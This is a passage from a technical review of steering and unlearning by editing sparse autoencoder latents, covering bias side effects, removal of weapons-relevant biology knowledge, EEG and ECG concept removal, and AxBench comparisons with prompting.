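The moderately worded prompts also changed immigration answers by about half as much as abortion answers, without an edit to any latent. The model seems to have learned that the two views go together, just as the models trained by Hahm and colleagues learned to connect owls with acacias. If so, editing even a perfectly isolated latent for opposition to abortion could change immigration answers. The strongly worded prompts had a much smaller side effect, so the link depends on how the model is led to adopt the view. The control reduces the need to explain the side effect by interference between dictionary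 directions, but does not rule it out.

Two latents had more useful effects. Steering with a latent for multiple perspectives at strength 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias questions. A latent for neutrality also reduced bias in all nine categories but slightly lowered accuracy. A bias score can improve because the model avoids taking sides, so scores on multiple-choice questions may overstate how much its other answers would improve. The results are also noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from only ten responses.

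Some later work on bias has used supervised directions instead. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) trained a steering vector on 300 examples for each of eight kinds of bias, then chose the layer that best separated the examples and tuned the strength on a validation set. Supervision avoids having to guess what a latent's label means, but the resulting direction may still represent things other than the bias.

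### Hazardous biology

Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a model while leaving everything else intact. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tested this on two small Gemma models, using questions about biology relevant to weapons. Editing individual biology latents made the models fail some of the questions, with very few side effects outside biology.

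Setting the latents to zero was ineffective. Farrell and colleagues had to multiply their activations by a negative number instead. If that number is −c, the edit is

h′ = h − (1 + c) z_j d_j

which is the same as ablation when c is 0. Ablation would fail if other latents, or the error term, also carried the knowledge. Splitting and absorption both predict this. Going past zero could then help by canceling what the other latents contribute along overlapping directions, in which case overlap would be useful to the edit. But a strong negative activation may also disrupt the computation without removing any specific feature. Comparing the contributions of all active latents along a probe for the relevant knowledge would help to decide between these explanations.

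The small number of side effects outside biology is easier to explain, because this edit, like ablation, changes nothing where the latent is silent.

Farrell and colleagues could remove several topics by editing several latents together, but the side effects were at least as large as those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing method that fine-tunes the model's weights. Interference could account for this, since edits along related directions can all push the same readout the same way. But combining edits also makes the total change to the activations larger, so excessive strength would explain the result equally well. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the dictionaries or the editing methods would have to improve before editing latents could compete with fine-tuning.

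Later work has developed editing methods and applied them to new topics. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) applies clamps conditionally. *LLM Neurosurgeon*, by Zhou, Patil and colleagues, uses latents to remove chosen topics from the larger Gemma 2 9B and reports preserving the model's overall behavior. Neither result establishes which mechanism caused the earlier side effects.

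### Clinical concepts in brain and heart signals

The best test for separating a selective edit from general damage comes from models of brain activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, 2026) studied three transformers that process EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. The researchers used recordings from 3,036 people to train all three models to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones, then trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations.

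To remove a concept such as age, they first estimated its direction with a linear classifier. They ranked the latents by the absolute overlap of their decoder directions with it, and clamped the top share f of the dictionary to the average values for a target group. Two probes, which they did not retrain after the edit, then measured how well the target concept and one other concept could still be detected. The measure was AUROC, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. The selectivity of the edit is the area between the two curves:

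S = ∫₀¹ (AUROC_other(f) − AUROC_target(f)) df

The final score subtracts the average S for clamping latents in random order. This control matters because clamping enough latents damages every probe, and the target's probe might simply be the more fragile one. The researchers found three outcomes:

- Some concepts were easy to detect and could be removed selectively. Examples are age and abnormality in later layers of the model SleepFM, and anti-seizure medication in the last layer of LaBraM.
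- Others were easy to detect, but removing them was no more selective than clamping random latents. Abnormality in the model REVE is an example, and so is age in the fourth layer of LaBraM.
- A person's sex was hard to detect in any of the models, so there was little to remove.

Age and illness are often related in patients, which could make their probes respond to the same information. But the same patients supplied the data for all three models, and abnormality could be removed selectively in SleepFM but not in REVE. The way each model represents the concepts must therefore also matter.

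This is the only one of these cases that used overlap to choose the edit. However, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues measured the latents' overlap with the target concept, not with the concept they wanted to protect. If interference caused the damage, overlap with the protected concept should be larger where the edit failed. Another possibility is that REVE spreads information about abnormality over so many latents that ranking them makes little difference. The researchers also note that a latent that fires for only one concept can still cause broad damage when clamped.

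These edits are much broader than changing a single latent. One successful edit restored a normal frequency pattern to an abnormal recording by changing 164 of SleepFM's 1,024 latents (16%). Each test also protected only one other concept, so an edit that counts as selective might still damage a third concept. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) adds that findings from such specialized models do not readily carry over to broader ones.

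*ECG-InterpBench* (2026) compared changing five latents with changing five of the model's own dimensions in five heart-signal models, adjusting the edits so that both methods had the same effect on the target. Side effects on unrelated groups of concepts were smaller with latents in all five models, by 0.014 to 0.087 on the benchmark's scale. Weaker edits cannot explain the difference, because the intended effects were equal. This agrees with the comparison between latents and neurons in SHIFT, but neither result shows whether lower overlap was the reason.

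### Latents compared with prompts and supervised directions

A side effect matters less if no other method does better. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Prompting did much better than every other method. Methods that add a direction to the activations did poorly, including those that learn the direction from labeled examples, and latents did worse than simple baselines.

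*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that the latents did badly partly because of how they were chosen and labeled. AxBench used existing labels written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent matched a tag such as "baseball" if it fired on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely fired in other posts. They excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little estimated effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches for each site.

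For several sites, these latents scored about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Prompting was still better overall, but the latents nearly matched it on the rating for including the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen changed more than the labels. They chose the best strength for each latent separately, whereas AxBench used one strength for all. The new concepts were also simpler, and scores for prompting rose. But when they tested 100 random latents with the old labels, the results were about as poor as in AxBench. The latents selected by their method steered better than random ones even with the old labels, so selection helped even without the new labels. Removing the filter for effect on the output made only a modest difference. The sparsity of the dictionary also mattered little, in contrast to what Wang and colleagues found.

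Wrong labels and poor selection therefore explain much of why latents missed their targets in AxBench. These problems may not explain the side effects, because the benchmark does not test unrelated abilities or behaviors, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not measure overlap. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a latent represents than for products. Their judge sometimes gave an answer a score of zero for concept inclusion when the answer was clearly about the concept.

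A label can also be wrong because of how researchers tested it. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, examined the practice of naming a latent after a concept if removing that concept from the input changes the latent's activity. In EEG models, removing brain waves of 8–12 Hz had 7.33 times as much effect on how often latents fired as removing a control band of equal width. But it also changed the signal far more, which accounted for much of the difference. When Cao and colleagues matched the size of the two changes to the signal, the ratio fell to 1.42, and in eight of 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer it was not above one.

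Better labels also cannot help if a latent's meaning depends on the context. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that, because of this problem, steering with latents is not yet reliable enough for debugging models. According to the paper, choosing steering vectors that disturb fewer other latents, as Chalnev and colleagues tried, would not solve it. The inconsistent effects that Hoang and colleagues found when ablating latents support this concern.
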